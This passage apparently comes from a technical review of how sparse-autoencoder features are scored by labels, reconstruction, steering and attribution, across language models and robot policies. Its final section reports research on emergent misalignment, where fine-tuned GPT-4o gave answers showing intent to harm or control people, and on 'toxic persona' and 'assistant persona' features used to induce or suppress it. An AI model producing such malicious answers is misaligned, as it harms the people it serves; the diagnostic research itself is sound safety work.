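If a feature fires in 10,000 passages, the 15 strongest are 0.15% of them. The test set includes weaker firings, so a label that fits only the strongest ones scores lower, but the model that writes the label is given only those 15. A neuron's apparent meaning also varies with the dataset that supplies its top examples, according to a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite in *Steering LLMs?*.

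A low label score is also hard to interpret. *DECODE* (2026) separates failures of the SAE, such as a feature that fires on passages with nothing in common, from failures of the model that writes the label, such as missing a topic or tone that all the passages share. In the second case the feature may be coherent, so discarding features with low label scores discards some that only needed a better description.

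The largest omission is the feature's effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which no one could learn from the inputs alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a "provocative" feature while debugging a misaligned model, and its top examples also did not show its effect.

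### Can a meaningless score look good?

Some label scores are high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The software marks a fixed number of tokens in every passage where the feature is silent, which is usually more than it marks in passages where the feature fires (3.6 against 1.9 on average). Chen wrote a rule that doesn't use the label and answers "no" whenever a passage has exactly the number of marks used for silent passages. Averaged over the two kinds of passage, the rule was right 96.9% of the time, while the language models given the label were right 83.8% of the time.

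The language models probably weren't using this shortcut, because the one Chen rechecked scored about the same without it. Labels do carry information: on ordinary passages without such cues, another scoring model's predictions correlated with the true strengths at 0.331 when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had a description of a different feature. But 84% isn't impressive when a rule that doesn't use the label gets 97%, so Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule next to every label score.

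Chen didn't find that the shortcut changes how features rank, but other choices do. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the label and the wording of the label, and found that choices like these account for most of the variance in scores. A feature that ranks near the top under one set of choices may therefore rank lower under another.

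Another way to test label scores is to compute them for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only when every occurrence of a word entered the network as a fresh random vector. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

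A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the word "dog", so an SAE can find a feature for it, and "fires on the word dog" is a correct label. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The label score is therefore accurate about when these features fire, but it doesn't measure whether they were learned, and it favors simple word detectors over abstract features that are harder to put into words.

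Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. When each direction had to stay close to its random starting value, the average label score was 0.88, versus 0.90 for a normal SAE. As with their reconstruction results, the small gap is weak evidence. In a harder test, they froze the encoder at random values, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

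That is clearly worse than an average of 0.90, so the label score does distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. But someone who looks only at the highest-scoring features could easily miss the difference. If the 200 sampled features were typical, about 22,000 of the dictionary's 73,728 features would have scored above 0.7 even though the encoder was random.

### Selective units in image networks

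Researchers asked whether recognizable units matter more to a network well before SAEs became common. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit of an image classifier a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average output on its favorite class and μ₂ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured each unit's importance by how much the network's loss rose. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

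*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. Removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a particular class while barely changing overall accuracy, and the unit's selectivity predicted that reduction reasonably well. The two results are compatible because a "dog" unit can be unimportant for classifying images in general but very important for classifying dogs, just as an SAE feature can rank low by its effect on loss but high by its influence on a chosen output.

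In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized average selectivity, rather than ablating units. They argued that ablation can't determine whether a network needed to learn selective units, and that it misses properties shared by several redundant units. Penalizing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, another network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

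Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the network had moved its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that selectivity had fallen for combinations as well. This check matters for SAEs because their features are directions rather than single units.

These findings are a reason to doubt that networks rely on their recognizable parts, but they don't transfer directly to SAE features. Class selectivity is only one way a unit can be meaningful. A unit that responds to fur is easy to describe but has low class selectivity, because cats, dogs and bears all have fur. And even if a network can be trained to work without selective units, one that has learned them may still depend on them.

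### Input features and output features

For language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separately scores how closely a feature matches the text that activates it and how strongly it promotes particular words. Both scores start from the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, as if the feature acted directly on the prediction. The 20 tokens with the highest resulting values are the feature's lens tokens.

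The input score is the share of the tokens with the strongest firings that are also lens tokens. To get the output score, Arad and colleagues amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They find the lens token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank r and probability p, and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the most likely next token with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

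Among 100 features scored from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, most had a high input score or a high output score and nearly zero on the other. Features with high input scores were common in the first half of the network and those with high output scores in the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both. A layer-8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while a layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with the hair feature at a suitable strength produced readable sentences about a girl's hair.

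A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". This large effect didn't raise the output score, which counts only lens tokens, because "school" apparently wasn't one of them. Features that act through other features will often score low for the same reason. The input score, in turn, doesn't measure how well a label describes a feature. A feature that fires on "Paris" and promotes "France" could have an excellent label and an input score of zero.

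The output score is useful for steering, though. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, where a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for including the intended concept, being fluent and following the instructions. They kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. LoRA in the table is a light form of fine-tuning.

| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench published them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
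| SAE features, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtered features score two to three times as high as AxBench's published figures. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the improvement was by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. They suggest that the rerun's unfiltered scores were higher than the published ones because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the LoRA and prompting averages include those concepts. Filtering by output score clearly helps, but it can't create a good feature for a concept that doesn't have one.

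### Label scores and steering across dictionaries

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between dictionaries' label scores and steering scores, but it depends heavily on sparsity. Among dictionaries with about 50 features firing per token, the correlation was 0.54, so the better-labeled dictionary also steered better in about 77% of pairs. The correlation was 0.18 at both 160 and 320 features, and −0.22 at 520. Each of these figures comes from only 15 dictionaries, and only the one for the sparsest group is clearly different from zero. Label scores may therefore be a reasonable guide only when choosing among very sparse dictionaries.

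Their method selects features by the change in next-token probabilities, without using a feature's meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selection by output score reached 0.233. Its gain was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.142 to 0.289, while selection by output score reached 0.255.

They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after this selection, but the correlation of −0.07 behind that claim, like the 0.30, was calculated across whole dictionaries. There is less evidence about single features. Arad and colleagues cite *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* for a weak negative correlation between how well a feature's description predicts when it fires and the feature's causal role.

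### A label for when, but not for what

A common way to check a label is to steer with the feature once, at a typical strength, and see whether the text changes as expected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing one strength is not enough. Their grid covers a range of positive and negative strengths for a single feature, a group of features and random directions.

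One feature of Qwen3-1.7B has the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires most on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should not make disclaimers less frequent. Researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted disclaimers in 96 replies at each amplification strength.

| Amount of the feature's direction added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
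|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At +500 the model instead began to write like a philosopher about "the nature of thought". But only 12 of the 96 replies passed a check for varied, non-looping text, and standard detectors for broken text had flagged none of them. So part of the drop in disclaimers may come from damage to the model's writing.

A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted it at moderate strength, the share of replies written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, so more than half of the replies had both a disclaimer and the "we" voice. A reader could have predicted the drop in disclaimers from the feature's label, but not the change of voice.

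In Qwen, subtracting three features together made some answers to everyday requests lose their content. For example, a tomato soup recipe kept its layout but was filled with codes such as "Vc. 100+". The features' labels, which were about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, would not lead a reader to expect this. The loss of content occurred in 7 of 72 replies. Subtracting five other groups of three features never caused it in 360 replies, although it often damaged the text in other ways.

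It is not known how common such mismatches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further coherent switch in style, but edits strong enough to change the style in that model usually also made the text incoherent.

### Writing descriptions from outputs

These results count against labels written only from inputs, but researchers can write other kinds. They have good reason to want some description, because a feature nobody can describe is hard to act on, even if its effect is large. Suppose attribution identifies the feature that made an agent delete a file. A developer who doesn't know what the feature represents can still ablate it, but can't predict which other tasks will change or decide which training examples to inspect.

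Gur-Arieh and colleagues described each feature using two kinds of output, its lens tokens and the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified it. They used two tests to compare these descriptions with ones based on the feature's top examples. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, along with neutral sentences, and the description passed if the feature was stronger on the first set. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge had to pick the text that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

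Top examples usually gave better descriptions of what activates a feature, while outputs gave better descriptions of what it does. For SAEs on Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for lens tokens and 55% for logit changes. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. A substantial share still failed to identify the steered text, so any label needs checking before someone relies on it for steering.

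Better labels can also come from people. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the features that fired on posts with that tag and rarely on others. After filtering by output score and keeping the 50 best matches, they got steering results on AxBench close to LoRA's, though below prompting. They report that the matched features had surprisingly strong effects on the tagged concept even without the output filter, so some of the poor steering in earlier tests probably came from wrong labels on usable features. The approach works only for concepts that someone has already tagged, which excludes most unexpected behavior.

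Output descriptions can cover some features that have no top examples. Computing lens tokens takes one matrix multiplication and no input text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues could describe features in Gemma-2 that had seemed dead and use the descriptions to find inputs that activated them.

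## Why the rankings disagree, and by how much

This example uses an invented dictionary of four features. Their directions are orthogonal and have length one, and the reconstruction is exact, so overlap and cancellation do not affect the rankings.

- A lies along an outlier direction. It fires on every token at strength 10, and removing it costs 0.01 nats per firing.
- B responds to syntax. It fires on half of all tokens at strength 2, and removing it costs 0.2 nats per firing.
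- C contributes to a harmful behavior. It fires on one token in 1,000 at strength 3, and removing it costs 0.5 nats per firing.
- D fires on mentions of a famous landmark, about one token in 100, at strength 5. Removing it costs 0.1 nats per firing.

Suppose also that, on prompts that provoke the harmful behavior, ablating A, B, C and D lowers the behavior's log-odds by 0.1, 0.5, 4 and 0 respectively, and that the features' label scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.98. The table gives each score, with its rank in parentheses. The reconstruction score is the firing rate times the squared strength, and the average loss is the firing rate times the loss per firing.

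| Feature | Reconstruction | Average loss (nats) | Effect on the harmful behavior | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outlier | 100 (1) | 0.01 (2) | 0.1 (3) | 0.5 (4) |
| B, syntax | 2 (2) | 0.1 (1) | 0.5 (2) | 0.6 (3) |
| C, harmful behavior | 0.009 (4) | 0.0005 (4) | 4 (1) | 0.85 (2) |
| D, landmark | 0.25 (3) | 0.001 (3) | 0 (4) | 0.98 (1) |

Each criterion ranks a different feature first. Reconstruction and average loss put five of the six pairs in the same order, but both rank C last, although it has by far the largest effect on the harmful behavior. Reconstruction and label scores agree on only one pair, D above C. Average loss and the effect on the behavior agree on three pairs, the number expected by chance.

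### What produces the differences

C comes last by average loss only because it is rare in ordinary text. In transcripts where C fired on a quarter of the tokens and the other features fired as usual, its average loss would be 0.125 nats, the highest of the four. Its reconstruction score would rise to 2.25, above B but far below A. Even if C fired on every token, that score would reach only 9. Using text where C fires more often can therefore fix the loss ranking here, but not the reconstruction ranking.

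Even then, reconstruction ranks A higher because it doesn't account for how sensitive the model is to each direction. A contributes 50 times as much as B to the reconstruction, but the model is 500 times less sensitive to A's direction than to B's, so removing A affects the loss only a tenth as much as removing B.

Reconstruction and average loss still give similar rankings because both include the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 1,000 in this example. A high correlation between the two scores across a real dictionary could likewise arise mostly because frequent features score high on both. Comparing features that fire about equally often would better test whether reconstruction predicts importance.

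Label scores depend only on when a feature fires, so D's score would be the same whether D had a large effect on the harmful behavior or none.

Reconstruction and KL divergence should rank features in roughly the same order if the model is about equally sensitive to every feature's direction, the features rarely overlap, and both scores use the same text. The effect on the loss and the effect on a chosen output are the same measurement if the output is the log probability of the token that actually came next and the prompts are the same. No formula connects label scores to influence, so whether they agree depends on what the model has learned. The steering experiments so far suggest a weak connection at best.

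### Why correlations can't determine the effect of an edit

Researchers often choose features to ablate or steer using a statistic computed without intervening on the model, such as the correlation between a feature's strength and the model's probability for the right answer. Guo and colleagues prove that no such statistic can determine what an edit will do without further assumptions about the later layers.

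A two-coordinate example of theirs shows the problem. Suppose the two numbers in an activation, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every prompt, and the output is x₂. Across prompts, x₁ predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. Yet adding 1 to x₁ alone does nothing. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because for any number t the formula

output = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

fits every prompt equally well. The part in parentheses is always zero until someone edits the activation. After that, adding 1 to x₁ changes the output by t, which could be anything.

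The general proof works the same way. The differences between the observed activations span some set of directions. Adding to the output any linear function that is constant along all of these directions leaves every observation unchanged. If the edit has a component outside that set, its effect can therefore take any value.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group in the test data had at most eleven prompts. Eleven activations differ along at most ten directions, and more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A large and varied collection of text would cover far more directions, so the theorem would matter less. Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which gives the output's response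 to a small edit in any direction.

### Three sources of the gap

A correlation can give the wrong answer even when the data vary in every direction. Guo and colleagues compare correlations with gradients using a linear probe, which here is a straight line fitted to predict the output from the activation's projection onto one feature's direction. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of an edit gives a predicted effect. They prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution, averaged over prompts, is exactly the sum of three terms.

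- *Curvature across prompts.* The probe fits one line through all the prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each. If an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the output is its cube, the fitted line has a slope of 1, but the local slope is 3 at both points. Guo and colleagues call this term the Stein residual.
- *Correlated activations.* When a feature gets stronger, other parts of the activation usually change too, including at other tokens. The probe credits the feature with their effects, but an edit changes only the feature. The example with two equal numbers belongs here. The name for this term, borrowed from econometrics, is the omitted-variable term.
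- *Edits that vary with sensitivity.* Ablation makes a bigger change where a feature is stronger, and the model may also be more sensitive there. Suppose a feature has strength 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is its square divided by 4. The probe predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.5 on average, while attribution gives 1. This term is zero for steering, where the edit is the same on every prompt.

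In the last example, the probe is right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and does nothing on the others, so the average drop is 0.5. Attribution estimates twice that drop because it extends the slope at strength 2 down to zero. The theorem measures how far a probe is from a gradient estimate, but only experiments can show which is closer to the effect of a real edit.

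All three terms are zero if the output is a linear function of the activation and the feature varies independently of everything else the output depends on. A researcher could then rank features by correlation, adjusted for how much each varies, and get the same order as from interventions.

### Probes and gradients against real edits

Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, completing a sentence with the right person's name, and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for testing. The output was the log probability of the correct answer.

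For the features with the largest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering edit. Much of that ratio is noise, because each slope comes from small groups of prompts. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, noise alone would make the slopes look 33 to 100 times too large even if they were correct on average. Noise doesn't explain the remaining factor of about four, since the observed ratio was more extreme than in any of 20,000 simulated runs for each model.

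Attribution predicted the effects of the same small edits almost perfectly, with the right sign in all 380 cases. This was close to guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small edit, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

Ablating whole features is a more demanding test. In cases where ablation had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely 91–97% of the time, depending on the model, while probes did so 17–35% of the time. The probes scored below chance partly because a prediction of "no change" counted as wrong. They used only the activation at the prompt's last token, so they predicted no change for every feature that was inactive there, including the many that fire only earlier in the prompt.

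The paper's other counts allow a fairer comparison, though they use the gradient estimate instead of the measured effect. For 331 combinations of feature and task, both methods predicted an effect large enough to matter, and they agreed on its sign in 217, or 66%. So probes carry some information about the direction of an effect, but not much. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens removed most of the blind spot, but the predicted effects were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attributions.

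Gradients lose their advantage as the edits get larger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the top candidate feature in each ranking was the one with the largest steering effect per unit of edit. The candidates came from FDFI, the statistical method behind the "Turkish" example, which uses only observed strengths and outputs. Edit sizes are in standard deviations of the activation's projection onto the feature or in multiples of the feature's maximum strength.

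| Ranking | 1 standard deviation | 10 standard deviations | 1× maximum | 2× maximum | 5× maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28. At the feature's maximum strength, attribution was still right more than half the time, and no other ranking beat chance by a clear margin. At five times the maximum, attribution was also barely better than chance. For most of the FDFI candidates, the effect measured at that strength differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. Anyone who plans to steer at five times the maximum therefore has to rank features by their measured effects at that strength.

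Removing many features at once can also be too large an edit for gradients to predict its effect accurately. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", attributions for ten features in Gemma-2-9B added up to a rise of 0.32 standard deviations in the log probability of "Italian", but ablating the ten together lowered it by 0.07.

Even so, attribution did well at choosing groups of features to ablate. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated them together on held-out prompts. The groups chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, the average effect was 0.47 standard deviations for attribution and 0.01 for probe slope. Attribution also beat FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for its average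 advantage included zero, so this study doesn't establish that gradients are better than every observational method.

### Looking for the right pattern

A ranking that uses only observed strengths can still find influential features if it looks for the right pattern. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested this on models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They picked out key points in the gripper's path and grouped those that recurred across attempts, such as grasping or releasing an object. They ranked features by whether their strength spiked or stepped up or down at those moments.

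They compared this "event" ranking with rankings by average strength over the whole task and by average strength near the events, and with a random choice. Like contribution to reconstruction, average strength favors features that fire often and strongly, although contribution to reconstruction depends on the squared strength. They zeroed the top three or five features from each ranking, one at a time, keeping the remainder, and measured how often the simulated robot completed its task.

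| Where the edit was made | No edit | Event ranking | Strength near events | Strength over the task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, removing the event ranking's top features lowered the success rate by 19.2 points on average, compared with 4.5 points for the top features by average strength over the task. The two rankings shared only 5% of their top features. Evidently the robot could mostly manage without the strongest features, but relied more on those that changed at the moment of a grasp.

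The choice of ranking made little difference in π0.5. No single feature mattered much in its vision-language part. In its action part, zeroing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from completing the task. The rankings may agree less than this suggests, because a success rate can't fall below zero, so the test can't distinguish a feature that is merely necessary from one that matters far more.

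Success is also only one possible output. When Jin and colleagues amplified a randomly chosen feature by a factor of 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher than before and still succeeded in all 30 trials. That feature would score zero in a ranking by effect on success, although amplifying it changed how the robot moved.

### What agents find when they can only observe

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, among 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write test sentences and see how strongly features fired on them, but they couldn't test features by steering. An evaluator then scored each chosen feature on selectivity (how well its firing strength separates texts about the concept from similar and unrelated ones) and on steering.

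Averaged over 20 concepts, the best agent on selectivity scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 for expert-chosen reference features. The best on steering scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. Some of the experts' features came from public collections of steering examples, which gave the experts an advantage over the agents. The gap suggests how much steering performance can be lost by choosing features only by when they fire.

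The selectivity and steering scores are related, however, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the ten agents. Agents that are better at research probably find better features in every respect, so this correlation is only weak evidence that the more selective of two good candidates will also steer better.

The measures can diverge widely for individual features. For Portuguese, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked a feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). But when the whole dictionary was ranked by strength on Portuguese text, its average position was about 49 times as far down as that of the experts' choice, so a search limited to the strongest features could easily have missed it. For real-estate listings, Kimi K3 accepted a feature that also fired on some other advertisements, while two other agents rejected it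 as too broad. Kimi's choice steered better than the narrower alternative, but 52.5% of its replies contained broken text, compared with 32.5% for the alternative.

Tan and colleagues compare single choices by different agents, not complete rankings of one set of features. The results therefore show that selectivity, strength and steering do not always go together, but not how often they diverge across a dictionary.

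### Features that match a concept but don't act on it

Some features correspond closely to a concept, yet changing them has little effect on the model's output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example from small transformers trained on artificial languages with known grammars. One SAE feature fired only on adjectives, but setting it to values across its whole range, including negative ones, had essentially no visible effect on the kinds of words the model produced. Another fired exactly when an arithmetic expression needed one more part to be complete, but changing it didn't alter how many parts the model added. Other features may have carried the same information, so the model could still have been counting, but neither feature controlled the output by itself.

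Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for the same problem in a test model whose true features were known. The model compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Researchers usually count a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Bal activated each true feature alone and checked whether the matching SAE feature fired.

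The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features never fired in a deliberately poor SAE, but the detailed results don't support that figure. The 77% comes from 17 of 22 matched pairs, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having a cosine above 0.9. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features (17%) never fired in the poor SAE, and 2 of 22 (9%) never fired in the good one.

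All five failures in the rerun have the same cause. The test model stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one direction for each pair. Because strengths can't be negative, the SAE feature fired for one member of the pair and never for the other, though its absolute cosine with the other was as high as 0.9998. The usual test for recovery ignores the cosine's sign. Keeping the sign would have revealed all five failures, so this is mainly a flaw in the test.

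The same cases also show that ablation and steering can rank a feature at opposite extremes. In one pair, the SAE feature never fired on one member, so it could not detect that member, and ablating it had no effect there. Yet subtracting the feature's direction raised that member's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

It is unclear how common this is in language models. Bal tested 83 concepts on a public GPT-2 SAE, with a lower cutoff of 0.5, and only seven had a matching feature. One of those seven features never fired, but seven is too small a sample to estimate a rate.

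### Whole dictionaries

The robot experiments also include a mismatch between reconstruction and behavior. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but patching in its reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 68% to zero. In the action part of π0.5, an SAE explained less of the variance (95.9%), but patching in its reconstruction left the success rate at 97.2%, about the same as without it.

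Jin and colleagues suggest that the failures come from how OpenVLA chooses actions. It produces each action as a series of tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change a token, and errors build up as the robot continues. A failing robot usually stopped moving, so its camera image stayed the same and nothing prompted it to move again. An outlier direction may also have inflated the variance explained, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, but in either case the variance explained did not predict the failures.

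SAEBench, a benchmark that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether SAEs with better reconstruction also do better on practical tasks. It covers more than 200 SAEs and eight kinds of evaluation. According to Bal's summary, improvements on "unsupervised proxy metrics", which include reconstruction error, didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. Some of that mismatch may be noise in the evaluations, since Chanin later found that quality metrics hardly agreed with one another on variants of a single dictionary design.

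Bal's artificial model gives a more extreme contrast. In the first set of runs, an SAE with 13 firing features per token had about a thirtieth of the squared error of an SAE with four, but it recovered only 11% of the well-represented features, while the SAE with four recovered all of them. With more features per token, an SAE can apparently rebuild an activation from combinations that match no true feature. But the later rerun with 13 features recovered 18 of the 22, so the size of the contrast depends heavily on the training run.

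There is also evidence that SAEs trained only to reconstruct can give good control over behavior. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

They first built a reference dictionary from three facts about each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for "the other name is Mary" was the average activation over prompts where that was true, minus the average over all prompts. The dictionary gives an estimate of how much control is possible when the researcher already knows what to look for.

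Makelov and colleagues then ran the same three tests on SAEs as on the reference dictionary. They checked whether the model could do the task using only the reconstruction, and whether it failed when the reconstruction was removed. They tried to change one fact, such as the other name, by editing a few features. They also checked whether features whose firing matched a fact had the expected effect when edited. Newer designs, including TopK, were competitive with the reference dictionary, and for some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, editing features changed the facts about as well as it did with the reference dictionary.

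The criteria should agree in this kind of setting. The sentences differ in only a few ways, and most of those differences matter for the answer, so an SAE that reconstructs them well has to capture what the model uses. Each fact is also either true or false, so differences in strength should distort the scores less. Makelov and colleagues still noticed that SAEs tended to learn features with larger magnitudes and to split one concept into many features. Splitting would lower the score of each resulting feature.

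The approach requires someone to know in advance which facts the model uses, and the results depended heavily on which facts were chosen. For this task, the three facts were already available from an earlier study that had traced the computation through GPT-2's attention heads.

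## Diagnosing and changing a known misbehavior

A team that has seen its model misbehave has examples of the behavior and usually some way to grade it, so it can rank features by their causal influence on that behavior. The main obstacle is the number of candidate features. According to a June 2026 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature strengths, and many of the features concern syntax or wording unrelated to safety. To choose which features to test by intervention, the team therefore needs a ranking that takes little compute. OpenAI tried two such rankings in 2025.

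### Features that grew stronger after bad training

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025; not the Wang and colleagues who trained 90 dictionaries) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. On 44 test questions, eight models trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers 56–71% of the time, while the original model gave none.

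To look for the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the test questions and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, using a dose of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and graded the answers.
3. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 doses and kept the largest one that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
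4. They subtracted the best features from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

This left ten features. The strongest fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and adding it to the original GPT-4o made 57% of the answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, while an OpenAI summary calls it a "misaligned persona" feature. Adding a feature for satirical bad advice made 43% of the answers misaligned, and the two weakest features reached 6%. Subtracting the toxic persona feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

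The increase in a feature's strength predicted these effects poorly. Of the ten features, the toxic persona feature ranked 10th by increase, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

The ten features also explain only part of what the models had learned. On a separate test of factual accuracy, the models trained on wrong advice gave incorrect answers 61–92% of the time. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced no factual errors, and steering with the most effective of the ten, a satire feature, produced them 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues had selected the features for their effect on general malice, so a team investigating why a model gave wrong medical advice would have to repeat the search, this time selecting features for their effect on accuracy.

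### What the misaligned models had lost

Ranking features by how much they strengthened misses those that weakened. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features that had weakened the most. The largest drop was in what is now called the "assistant persona" feature, and adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other features that restored good behavior all increased incoherence.

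The feature's top examples in web text are instructional and consumer-oriented explanations, which don't suggest a safeguard. Its role became clearer in chat transcripts, where it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

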